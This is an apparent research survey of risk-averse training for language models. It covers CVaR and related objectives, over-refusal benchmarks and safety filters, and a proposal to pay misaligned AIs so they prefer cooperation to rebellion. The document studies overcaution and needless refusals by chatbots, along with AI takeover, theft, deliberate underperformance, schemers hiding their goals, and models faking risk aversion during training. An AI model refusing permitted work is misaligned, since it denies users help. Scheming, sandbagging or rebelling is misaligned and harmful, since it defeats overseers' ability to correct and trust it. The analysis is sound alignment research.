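The constraint that Chittepu and colleagues place on harmfulness, in a method called RAD, compares the harm scores of the trained model with those of the starting model at every quantile. If Q(q) is the trained model's harm score at quantile q and Q₀(q) is the starting model's, the constraint is

∫₀¹ w(q) (Q₀(q) − Q(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

where w(q) sets how much each quantile matters and κ is the required improvement. The harm scores come from responses to many prompts, so this is again the tail across prompts. Equal weights correspond to average harm, while weights only on the worst quantiles correspond to CVaR.

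The subscript + means that the constraint counts improvements and ignores deterioration. With equal weights, improvements worth 12 points at some quantiles and deterioration worth 5 at others would satisfy κ = 10, even though average harm fell by only 7. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

Besides the CVaR and exponential weights, they tried five other sets of weights. The table compares all seven with Safe RLHF, whose responses were safe 93% of the time. The last column comes from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses to each request was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

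| Weights | Safe responses | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench: wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | Comparable | 38% / 40% |
| One quantile only | 88% | Lower | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 29% / 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | Lower | 34% / 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | Comparable | 30% / 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | Comparable | 28% / 20% |
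| Wang | 96% | Comparable | 25% / 26% |

Some versions became less helpful without clearly becoming safer. The single-quantile version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and gave a smaller share of safe responses on average, though that share varied by about ten percentage points between runs. The power and exponential versions became safer with no clear loss of helpfulness.

The helpfulness ratings would probably fall if a model refused many harmless requests. But they also reflect everything else that makes a response useful, so we can't tell from them how much of a drop comes from refusals. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training, and may not resemble ordinary use. A model that refused everything would do well on HarmBench, because the requests there are harmful.

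A related method is cautious about measurement error. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limit average harm, as Safe RLHF does, but they require a margin:

average harm + K × standard deviation of harm ≤ limit

K is larger when the developer wants more confidence and smaller when there are more samples. After training, the algorithm tests the model on held-out data. If the test doesn't show with the chosen confidence that average harm is below the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

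This extra pessimism did not make the models less helpful than those trained with Safe RLHF. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the Llama-3.2-3B version more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30%. It rated the same version more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29%. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable helpfulness, so the gain in helpfulness must come from differences in how well training worked. The paper's main results don't include a separate test of refusals.

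### Searching for rare bad responses

Standard RLHF can make bad responses so rare that they almost never appear in training, even if they still occur too often for a chatbot that answers billions of questions. The model then gets little direct training signal to make them rarer. CVaR training doesn't solve this by itself, because even the worst fraction of responses in a small batch may contain nothing seriously wrong.

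Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find such responses. Their method, RePULSe, works as follows:

1. The main model generates responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.
2. The second model generates low-scoring responses that the main model might plausibly give.
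3. Training makes those responses less likely in the main model.
4. The second model keeps learning as the main model changes.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible continuations, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Standard methods quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

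They also trained SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per update, so they gave it half as many updates. It still achieved a better combination of average return and rate of bad responses, mainly where that rate was already low. Even at the best settings, making bad responses rarer lowered the average return.

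RePULSe's advantage depended on enough training. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker and training took longer to converge, standard methods with twice as many updates did much better.

### What the tests could detect

The evaluations differ in how likely they would be to notice a needless refusal:

| Method | Where it applies caution | Result that needless refusals might lower |
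|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF | Worst responses across prompts | None, since the tasks don't allow a real refusal |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Worst responses to each prompt | None for the safety task |
| RAD | Distribution of harm across prompts | Helpfulness rating |
| High-confidence safe RLHF | Average harm, with a margin for error | Helpfulness rating |
| RePULSe | Low-scoring responses to each prompt | Average return on ordinary and adversarial prompts |

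RAD and high-confidence safe RLHF provide some evidence against a general collapse in usefulness, since several versions were at least as helpful as Safe RLHF. RePULSe's average return is weaker evidence, because a reward model might rate a polite refusal fairly well. A direct test would be to train one model at several values of α, keep everything else fixed, and count refusals on an over-refusal benchmark. The test would also need difficult but harmless questions, where the possibility of a wrong answer should make refusal most likely.

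### When reward models disagree

The argument that a perfect learner would ignore α assumes that each response has one fixed rating. A developer can instead use a pessimistic ensemble, training several reward models and scoring each response by its lowest rating, to keep the language model from exploiting one reward model's mistakes.

Suppose three reward models rate an answer 3, 2 and −1, and rate a refusal 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The answer has a much higher average, 1.33 against 0.4, but its lowest rating is −1, while the refusal's is 0.3. To maximize the lowest rating, even a model that can write any text should refuse, unless another answer's lowest rating is above 0.3.

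This is caution by specification, and it comes from disagreement between the reward models, not from the language model's own randomness. It would probably affect unfamiliar requests most, since reward models have had less chance to learn consistent ratings for them. Adding reward models can also make the objective stricter, because each new model can lower the minimum rating but never raise it.

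### What reasoning training suggests about lost exploration

Researchers training models for mathematics and other reasoning tasks often worry that a model will settle on a few familiar solutions. *SPS* (2026) defines exploration in this setting as increasing the likelihood of correct lines of reasoning that the model doesn't usually produce. It estimates exploration with pass@k, the expected best score among k attempts at the same problem.

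*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a risk-seeking objective, which gives extra weight to good outcomes. It argues that this is critical because a pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a narrow range of responses, and rewarding exceptional attempts can help the model move beyond that range. The objective is meant to better balance pass@k and pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

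CVaR pushes in the opposite direction, and the effect can be extreme when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the model solves a problem with probability p. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

CVaR_α = max{0, (p − (1 − α))/α}

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so pass@32 rewards it for an approach that rarely works. CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at 0 until the model solves the problem more than 90% of the time.

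This is a tail barrier within a single problem. Training on CVaR for each problem would give the model no direct signal to improve on problems it usually failed. If "I don't know" earned even 0.1 points, it would score higher than answering under this objective until the model's success rate reached 91%. A model that initially succeeded on 5% of attempts might therefore learn to abstain long before it learned to solve the problem.

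The barrier comes from the all-or-nothing reward. The chatbot studies use ratings that vary from response to response, so exact ties are much less likely. A gradual schedule like CeSoR's might also help. But the calculation suggests that risk aversion could be particularly harmful to training on hard reasoning problems, where a rare correct attempt may be the only useful example.

### Risk aversion about other agents

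Risk aversion can also lead agents to do more. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a reward but are each penalized for their own effort. Such agents have a reason to free-ride, or let their partners do the work. Free-riding also makes them unreliable with new partners, who may do less.

The agents are risk-averse about what their partners will do. Each considers its average payoff against different partner behaviour, including behaviour worse than expected, with a penalty for assuming behaviour too far from the partner's actual strategy. This is equivalent to entropic risk with the partner's actions as the source of uncertainty. As λ rises, the agent gives more weight to partner actions that would lower its payoff.

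One example has two robots pushing an object towards a target at distance D. Their shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − D)², where a₁ and a₂ are their efforts, and each also loses half the square of its own effort. The robots choose with some randomness, so each one's effort has a variance v. When neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the definitions imply an average effort of

D/(3 − λv)

for λv below 1. If D = 10, each robot's payoff, leaving out the constant cost of the randomness, changes as follows:

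| λv | Average effort by each robot | Payoff to each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 3.33 | −11.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −10 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 5 | Close to −12.5 |

Moderate risk aversion makes both robots better off because each relies less on the other. Too much makes them worse off than risk-neutral robots because they put in too much effort, so an agent can be overcautious without being inactive.

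Qu and colleagues also prove a limit on free-riding in two-player games where both players have the same options, rewards and costs. At equilibrium, the players' effort costs can differ by at most √(C/λ), where C depends on the game and on how randomly the players act. Quadrupling λ therefore halves this limit. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner has the most to lose if the partner stops, so risk aversion gives it a reason to contribute.

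They then built the idea into a training algorithm and compared it with independent PPO, a standard method for training several agents. Independent PPO often produced free-riders, while the risk-averse agents did not free-ride and worked more reliably with partners they hadn't trained with. A small preliminary experiment extended the approach to teams of language models. But in some games, risk aversion made the agents too conservative and lowered their performance.

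## Whether over-refusal in chat models comes from risk aversion

Over-refusal, the most familiar form of excessive caution in AI, can arise without risk-averse training, though it can look like a sign of it. Ordinary training on average reward can teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests if the reward penalises harm heavily or gives too little credit for helping. Filters that block requests have a similar effect without training the model.

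There is little evidence that tail objectives such as CVaR cause commercial chatbots' refusals. Zhao and colleagues note that research on CVaR and worst-case training has generally considered only small-scale problems. But developers don't publish their full training objectives, so outsiders can't rule out tail objectives as a cause.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether a model has wrongly declined a request, and tells it to look for requests that sound harmful but are benign. One example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process". Programmers "kill" a program to stop it running, but the question shares most of its words with one about killing a snake. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench collect such prompts, and the over-refusal rate is the share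 that a model declines.

That rate means little without a matching test on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes both tests. They cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them with no system prompt and then with the standing instructions used on its claude.ai website:

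| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt | Harmful requests assisted, no system prompt | Harmful requests assisted, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

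The system prompt made every model refuse more harmless requests and help with fewer harmful ones. Instructions can therefore increase over-refusal after training.

Different degrees of caution can't explain all the differences between models. With the system prompt, Fable 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 and assisted with fewer harmful ones. A stricter α or a larger penalty for harm would normally improve one rate and worsen the other, so Fable 5 is probably better at telling harmful and harmless requests apart.

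Over-refusal can be far more common on other tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, found rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Changing the system prompt noticeably changed a model's rate there too. Prompts that called for more scrutiny made some models refuse more, but had little effect on others or even reduced refusals in certain categories.

### Filters around the model

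Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Those safeguards can affect users much more than the model's own tendency to refuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the system passed about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

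The questions differed from those in Anthropic's own tests, but the gap between 0.01% and nearly 100% is so large that the model's training probably doesn't explain it. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, but still expects the filters to block some benign uses. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol can inconvenience benign users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

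Strict filtering does less harm to users when a fallback model answers the filtered requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with filters was to use Opus for everything, so users are still better off overall if a few per cent of their requests go to Opus.

Suppose a harmless request is worth 1 point if the strong model answers it and 0.9 if a weaker fallback model does. A harmful request loses 9 points if the strong model answers it and nothing if the weaker one does. Without the fallback, a risk-neutral developer would let a request through if it had at most a 10% chance of being harmful. With the fallback, filtering out a harmless request loses only 0.1 points, so the limit falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. The risk-neutral developer then filters almost as strictly as a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 would without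 a fallback.

### How a risk-neutral model learns to refuse

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes over-refusal to superficial similarities between harmless and harmful prompts. Strengthening safety training so that a model rejects more harmful prompts may also make it reject a disproportionate number of harmless prompts that look harmful. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity-related coding tests, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

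Suppose a model can't tell which requests containing the word "kill" are harmful, and one in five of them is. It earns 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses 9 for answering a harmful one and scores 0 for refusing. If it answers them all, its average score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. A risk-neutral model would therefore refuse them all, even though four fifths are harmless. If it could tell them apart, it would answer only the harmless ones and average 0.8.

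Giving the model more information should help in this situation. In *AOR-Bench*, adding a written description of the background lowered average over-refusal in every model tested. This result is also consistent with risk aversion, because a risk-averse model would answer more often once it learned that a request was probably harmless.

If refusals and useful answers both score 0, any chance of harm makes refusing the better choice. This is true at every α, including α = 1, so even without a tail objective, training can produce a model that refuses everything.

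Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, guard against over-refusal by including ordinary harmless tasks in safety training and rewarding helpful answers to them. They warn that without such tasks, training could collapse into strict refusals. Chittepu and colleagues note a related problem in standard RLHF, where using a single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness can lead to blanket refusals on sensitive prompts. However, *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* quotes earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found that a reward model trained on both kinds of preference could favour helpful answers where appropriate and polite refusals of harmful requests.

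**Graders that accept any refusal.** For harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar calculate an answer's safety reward as 1 minus the highest harmfulness score from a moderation tool. A one-line refusal should score close to 1. A careful answer that helps a user with an innocent purpose can hardly score higher, and may score lower if it mentions something dangerous. If a developer puts ambiguous requests in the harmful set, the model will learn from this reward to refuse them.

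A grader can also penalise responses that try to reduce harm. In one of Anthropic's harmful-request tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Many responses like this discouraged drug use, yet the grader flagged them for their procedural detail. Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative and measures refusals of benign requests separately. If such a grader were the only training reward, it would favour a bare refusal over advice that might protect someone.

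### Telling a lopsided reward from a tail objective

Researchers can't tell from refusal rates whether a developer used a tail objective. When a good answer earns 1 point, a risk-neutral model with a penalty of 99 for harm refuses if the chance of harm is above 1%. A model with a penalty of 9 has the same limit if it uses CVaR at α = 0.1 or entropic risk with λ of about 0.39. With these settings, all three models would refuse the same requests if trained perfectly.

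They would behave differently if the value of a good answer changed. In this table, the penalty stays at 99 for the risk-neutral model and at 9 for the other two:

| Value of a good answer | Risk-neutral, penalty 99 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic risk, λ ≈ 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 9.2% | 3.0% |

The CVaR model won't answer if the chance of harm is above 10%, however valuable the answer would be. The entropic model has a similar ceiling at about 3%, and the risk-neutral model has none. A tester could look for a ceiling by asking a series of questions in which a good answer becomes more valuable while the chance and severity of harm stay the same.

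Such a test would require knowing how the model's reward scores each answer. A reward model might give almost the same rating to an answer that saves someone an hour and one that saves someone's life. A risk-neutral model trained on that reward would also appear to have a ceiling. Someone who sees only the refusals can always find a set of penalties that would lead a risk-neutral model to refuse in the same cases.

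### Remedies that leave the risk measure alone

Kim and Kumar reduced over-refusal by changing how a model reasons about harm. They first gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and examined their reasoning and answers. The models rarely explored harmful possibilities in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar suspect that the models often settle on a response in advance and use the reasoning only to justify it. All the prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't directly show that this habit makes models refuse harmless requests.

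Their method, SEAR, trains a model to consider how a request could lead to harm and then return to a safe answer. It works as follows:

1. On a harmful prompt, the reasoning earns more reward as it becomes more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3.
2. The final answer earns a separate reward for being safe.
3. On a harmless prompt, the response earns a reward for helpfulness.
4. The algorithm applies the first reward only to the words of the reasoning and the second only to the words of the answer.

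When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless tasks and made the answers less helpful. When they then trained only on responses whose answers weren't already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because the base model's safe answers usually followed safe reasoning.

They tested safety with two kinds of automated attack and measured compliance on XSTest and two other collections of harmless but alarming prompts. The combined score is the square root of the average of the two squared rates:

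| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| Same rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Reward for a safe answer, without the reasoning reward | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and much larger model | 0.909 |

The first three models have 1.5 billion parameters and share the same starting model, training data and reward models. For each, Kim and Kumar trained four copies and averaged their weights. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals, and a model that was perfectly safe but refused every harmless request would still score 0.707. But Kim and Kumar report that SEAR had the lowest over-refusal of the models they compared.

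All three methods train the model for high average reward, so their results show that developers can improve the balance between safety and refusal without changing how risk-averse the model is. The results don't measure how much a tail objective would have worsened that balance.

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5 in 2025. It had previously trained models to comply or refuse largely according to what the user seemed to intend. This works poorly for subjects such as biology, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed instructions could help someone cause harm. With its newer method, safe completions, OpenAI judges the safety of the response itself and trains the model to be as helpful as its safety policy allows. OpenAI reports better safety in both controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. The improvement was especially large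 on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses.

Safe completions give the model a useful option between full compliance and refusal. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 if it is harmless and −9 if it causes harm, and the chance of harm is 20%. A general answer scores 0.6 if it is harmless, and its chance of causing the same harm is 1%. The detailed answer averages −1, the general answer averages about 0.5, and a refusal scores 0. A risk-neutral model that could only comply fully or refuse would refuse, but with the third option it gives the general answer.

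A model trained for CVaR at α = 0.1 would still refuse, because the general answer's CVaR is −0.36. Under a strict tail objective, a model may refuse even when a good partial answer is available, so this remedy would work best when the model originally refused because it lacked alternatives.

Developers can also state explicitly that refusing has a downside. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version treats overcaution as a real risk and describes failing to help as usually a loss, even if sometimes a justified one. In the threshold formula, this amounts to a penalty for declining. The constitution doesn't give the penalty a numerical value, so its effect depends on how Anthropic turns the principle into training rewards.

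### Whether a lopsided reward is risk aversion in effect

One could argue that this distinction makes little practical difference, because what matters is how the model treats rare harm, whichever formula the developer used. If a harmful answer does 9 times as much harm as a good answer does good, a developer who sets the penalty at 99 makes the model act as if it were risk-averse. For entropic risk, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since a CARA agent is also a risk-neutral agent with the reward −exp(−λR).

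The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives some support to the view that over-refusal comes from risk aversion. It defends Anthropic's decision to put avoiding missed harms ahead of avoiding false alarms. A user whose harmless question gets blocked might reasonably call that decision risk-averse.

This is a fair description of behaviour, but it depends on knowing how bad the harm is. If a dangerous answer is 99 times as bad as a good one is good, a penalty of 99 is accurate and the model is risk-neutral about real outcomes. Economists can measure risk aversion against amounts of money, but the harm a chatbot might do has no agreed unit, so two people can disagree about whether the same model is risk-averse or has the right penalty.

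The distinction also affects how a developer can fix over-refusal. If training already maximises the average reward, there is no α to raise, and the developer has to change the penalties, the data or the filters. A large penalty also keeps the full value of very good answers in the objective, so training avoids blindness to success.

### The experiment that would decide it

A good version of the direct test, in which only α changes, would have these steps:

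1. Choose one starting model, one set of prompts and one reward that gives credit for helpful answers.
2. Train copies at several levels, such as α = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with the same algorithm and amount of training.
3. Train more copies at α = 1 with larger penalties for harm.
4. Test every copy on new harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming.

If harmless refusals rise as α falls, the tail objective can cause over-refusal. Researchers could then use the copies from the third step to test whether it causes more over-refusal than a lopsided reward, by comparing how often models refuse harmless requests when they assist with the same share of harmful ones. They should also calculate each model's CVaR on the training reward. If a model trained on the tail objective refuses more than another copy that has a better CVaR at the same α, the extra refusals come from a failure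 to learn the objective. Researchers would also need to decide in advance whether the tail covers responses to many prompts or many responses to the same prompt, since the two can affect refusals differently.

The tests would have to be large if refusals are as rare as in recent Claude models. Researchers would need about 4,700 harmless prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 0.5% to 1% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 700. Both figures ignore variation between training runs, so each setting would also need several runs.

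No published study seems to have measured both kinds of error in this way. Liu and colleagues varied α in a single model and scored the worst fifth of its responses on the safety task, but they didn't test harmless requests. The score fell from 8.42 at α = 0.12 to 6.12 at α = 0.46, so stricter settings made the worst responses safer.

Chittepu and colleagues' helpfulness results come closer to showing whether risk aversion causes over-refusal. On prompts where their version with CVaR weights was less helpful than Safe RLHF, its response was safe 98% of the time. The figure for their version with equal weights was 83%, though it varied by 14 percentage points between runs. These results would fit the CVaR version losing helpfulness by refusing or hedging, but they would also fit it giving safe answers that were poorly written.

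Researchers could use the adjustable model built by Liu and colleagues for a first test of whether risk aversion causes over-refusal. For the test to be useful, they would need to retrain the model with a reward for helpful answers, because its safety reward doesn't measure helpfulness. They could then give it the prompts from XSTest and count refusals as they changed α, without training a new model for each level.

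## Language models trained to avoid gambles over resources

Developers can also make an AI risk-averse about what it gains for itself. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggested this in a Forethought proposal in June 2026. They want an AI to be a CARA agent with respect to its own money, computing power and other resources, so that if it had harmful goals, it would prefer modest pay to a risky rebellion. The AI could turn down a gamble with its own $100 and still recommend a bold investment to a user who wants one. The proposal therefore needs training that makes the AI cautious about its own resources without making it timid about the user's work.

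### Buying cooperation

Suppose an AI has goals that its developers didn't intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral, the developers would have to offer it more than half of those resources to make it prefer cooperating. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would accept much less because its utility levels off. At λ = 0.01 per dollar, going from $1,000 to the whole universe adds almost nothing to its utility.

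Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that rebellion succeeds and p its estimate of the chance that people keep their promise to pay. If a failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, the AI cooperates when the offer is larger than

(1/λ) ln[p/(p − s)]

With s = 50% and p = 51%, this is just over $393, which Forethought rounds up to $394. Paid as a wage, it comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough. But if it thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, no payment would be enough. The proposal is therefore meant for AIs whose rebellion might well fail, not for extremely powerful ones.

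Thornley and MacAskill chose CARA partly because a CARA agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices. Saving its wages therefore doesn't make an AI more willing to gamble on a takeover, and a trainer can tell whether the AI chose correctly without knowing the AI's estimate of its own wealth.

### How a cautious AI could do bold work

An AI that is risk-averse about its own pay may still avoid risks in a user's project if its pay depends on the result. Forethought proposes designing the pay so that taking risks is worthwhile, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own money.

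Suppose an AI with λ = 0.01 can choose a project with a 60% chance of earning the user $1,000, or one that earns $500 for certain. The first is better on average. If the AI receives 10% of the profit, it values the first project at about $48 and the second at $50, so it plays safe. The fix is to make the AI's utility, not its pay, proportional to the result:

pay = −(1/λ) ln(1 − β × result)

Here β sets the overall size of the payments. With β = 0.0005, the AI gets $69.31 for a $1,000 profit and $28.77 for a $500 profit. It now values the risky project at $35.67 and chooses it, as a risk-neutral user would want.

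Thornley and MacAskill would use the same formula in a training method they call Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. The developer keeps the ordinary reward, but also pays the AI according to the formula and lets it see each payment. The policy with the highest average reward is also the best policy for a CARA agent that cares about its pay. Successful attempts keep their full weight in training, so blindness to success can't arise.

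This makes it harder to tell whether the method has worked. An AI that ignored its pay and sought only reward would rank policies in the same order as a risk-averse AI, so good performance in training wouldn't show that an AI had become risk-averse. Forethought derives the formula but doesn't test the method. It also notes that the method needs rewards with more than two possible values, because with only two, every agent tries to make the higher one more likely.

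Another worry is that an AI might lose interest in working as it gets richer. Thornley and MacAskill reply that utility functions describe choices between gambles and don't determine how much effort an agent will make for another dollar. They also argue that pay could make a misaligned AI more useful by giving it a reason not to underperform deliberately. If doing a task properly would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the AI with λ = 0.01 would want $1.99.

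### When the AI is too cautious to cooperate

More risk aversion makes rebellion less attractive, but it also makes small, reliable thefts more attractive. For example, an overly risk-averse AI prefers stealing a near-certain $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394. At λ = 0.1, offering more money wouldn't help, because even a 51% chance of an unlimited payment is worth less to this AI than the theft. If it trusted the offer more and were 90% sure of being paid, $12 would be enough.

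A similar problem could arise with a cautious schemer, an AI that hides its goals but is too wary to rebel. Developers might offer to pay it for admitting that it is misaligned. If it thinks they might modify it and keep the money, it could refuse every deal because staying quiet looks safer, and the developers wouldn't learn about its goals. Forethought suggests making offers more credible through public commitments, a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay, and a long record of honouring small deals.

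An AI that already wanted vast resources and understood that it was in training could fake risk aversion until it had a chance to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this could happen, but they hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can scheme. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples.

The text a language model learns from may portray people who avoid gambles as timid, unambitious or prone to regret. Training the model to avoid gambles over money might therefore give it those traits too. Forethought recommends testing for this and, if necessary, adding training text about risk-averse characters who behave well.

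Some evidence links a model's attitude to risk with its other traits. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. They warn that this can discourage valuable risk-taking. The worry about timid personas is that the reverse also happens, with training in risk aversion changing a model's other traits.

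Risk-averse training can most directly make an AI overcautious at work through what the AI wants to buy. If the AI values human welfare and can buy more of it at a constant rate, risk aversion about money implies risk aversion about welfare. Forethought describes an AI refusing an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future.

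Paying the AI reduces this problem, because it can use the money to make a catastrophe less bad. If it expects to receive and spend its pay in half of all catastrophes, it will obey instructions that roughly double the risk of one. If it expects to do so in 90% of them, it will accept a tenfold increase. But when the risk is already tiny, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would obey only if it expected to receive and spend its pay in more than 99.9% of catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with an AI that values following instructions within limits.

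### From $100 gambles to astronomical stakes

Developers can't offer an AI real chances to take over the world during training, so its risk aversion has to carry over from small gambles to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this. They trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safer "cooperate" option in about 2% of the astronomical-stakes questions. After training, the rate depended on the method:

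| Training method | What the model learns from | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Worked answers by a CARA agent | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions where the best options are tied | About 70% |
| Preference pairs | CARA answers ranked above risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Activation steering | No retraining; a fixed change to the model's internal signals | 39% |

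The researchers found similar effects in four other models, but they conclude that risk aversion doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even with the best methods, the model chose the riskier option about 30% of the time.

These percentages don't show whether a model is too cautious, because the only wrong answers to the questions with medium, high and astronomical stakes are too risky. A model that always took the most cautious option would get a perfect score on those questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to distinguish measured risk aversion from excessive risk aversion, and a developer could use it to penalise excessive caution during training.

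The benchmark also tests choices about other resources. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned risk aversion partly carried over to GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money. This is good generalisation in one sense, but Thornley and MacAskill don't want agents to be cautious with a user's money unless the user asks for it.

### Teaching a model to be "risk-averse, not timid"

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the distinction directly. They wrote constitutions, which are short first-person descriptions of an AI's character. One trait was "I am risk-averse, not timid", followed by a commitment to accept small risks when they are clearly worthwhile. Another was to be cautious only with the AI's own resources and to follow users' preferences about the users' resources. Some versions added worked examples, half ending in the safe option and half in the gamble.

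The researchers wrote 12 versions and used each to train two Qwen and two Gemma models:

1. The model responds to open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a stable job for one that pays 20% more but is less secure.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, acts as the teacher.
3. Training makes each word the model wrote more or less likely, depending on how likely the teacher would have been to write it.
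4. After 500 rounds of this, the researchers test the model without the constitution in its prompt.

The prompts came from 960 situations and didn't include menus of gambles like those in the benchmark. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations, which do include such menus.

Character training worked much better on the Gemma models than on the Qwen models. Averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes, the best version of Gemma-4-31B chose the cooperative option 91% of the time, up from 14% before training. Gemma-4-12B went from 10% to 86%. The best version of Qwen3.5-9B reached only 54%, and the best version of Qwen3.8-27B only 39%. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models scored about 85%, so the Qwen models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but training was less effective at making them follow it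 without the prompt.

### The steal test

Dhoot and colleagues tested for excessive caution with questions that had a "steal" option, which an agent with λ = 0.1 would choose but one with λ = 0.01 would not. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose it. The character-trained models are the ones with the highest cooperation rates, and the column after them shows results for the same constitution used as a prompt.

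| Model | Untrained | Character training | Constitution in prompt | Imitation | Tie training | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 45% | 10% | 4% | 26% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32% | 37% | 7% | 28% | 24% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 24% | 29% | 4% | 2% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18% | 39% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 19% |

A "steal" answer doesn't always indicate timidity. In one question, the cooperative option has an 82% chance of paying $749. The steal option pays $1,670 on average and has a 14% chance of paying nothing. An agent with λ = 0.1 prefers the steal option because it is less likely to pay nothing, and a risk-neutral agent would also choose it, for its higher average. When prompted to be risk-neutral, the four models chose steal options 20–23% of the time.

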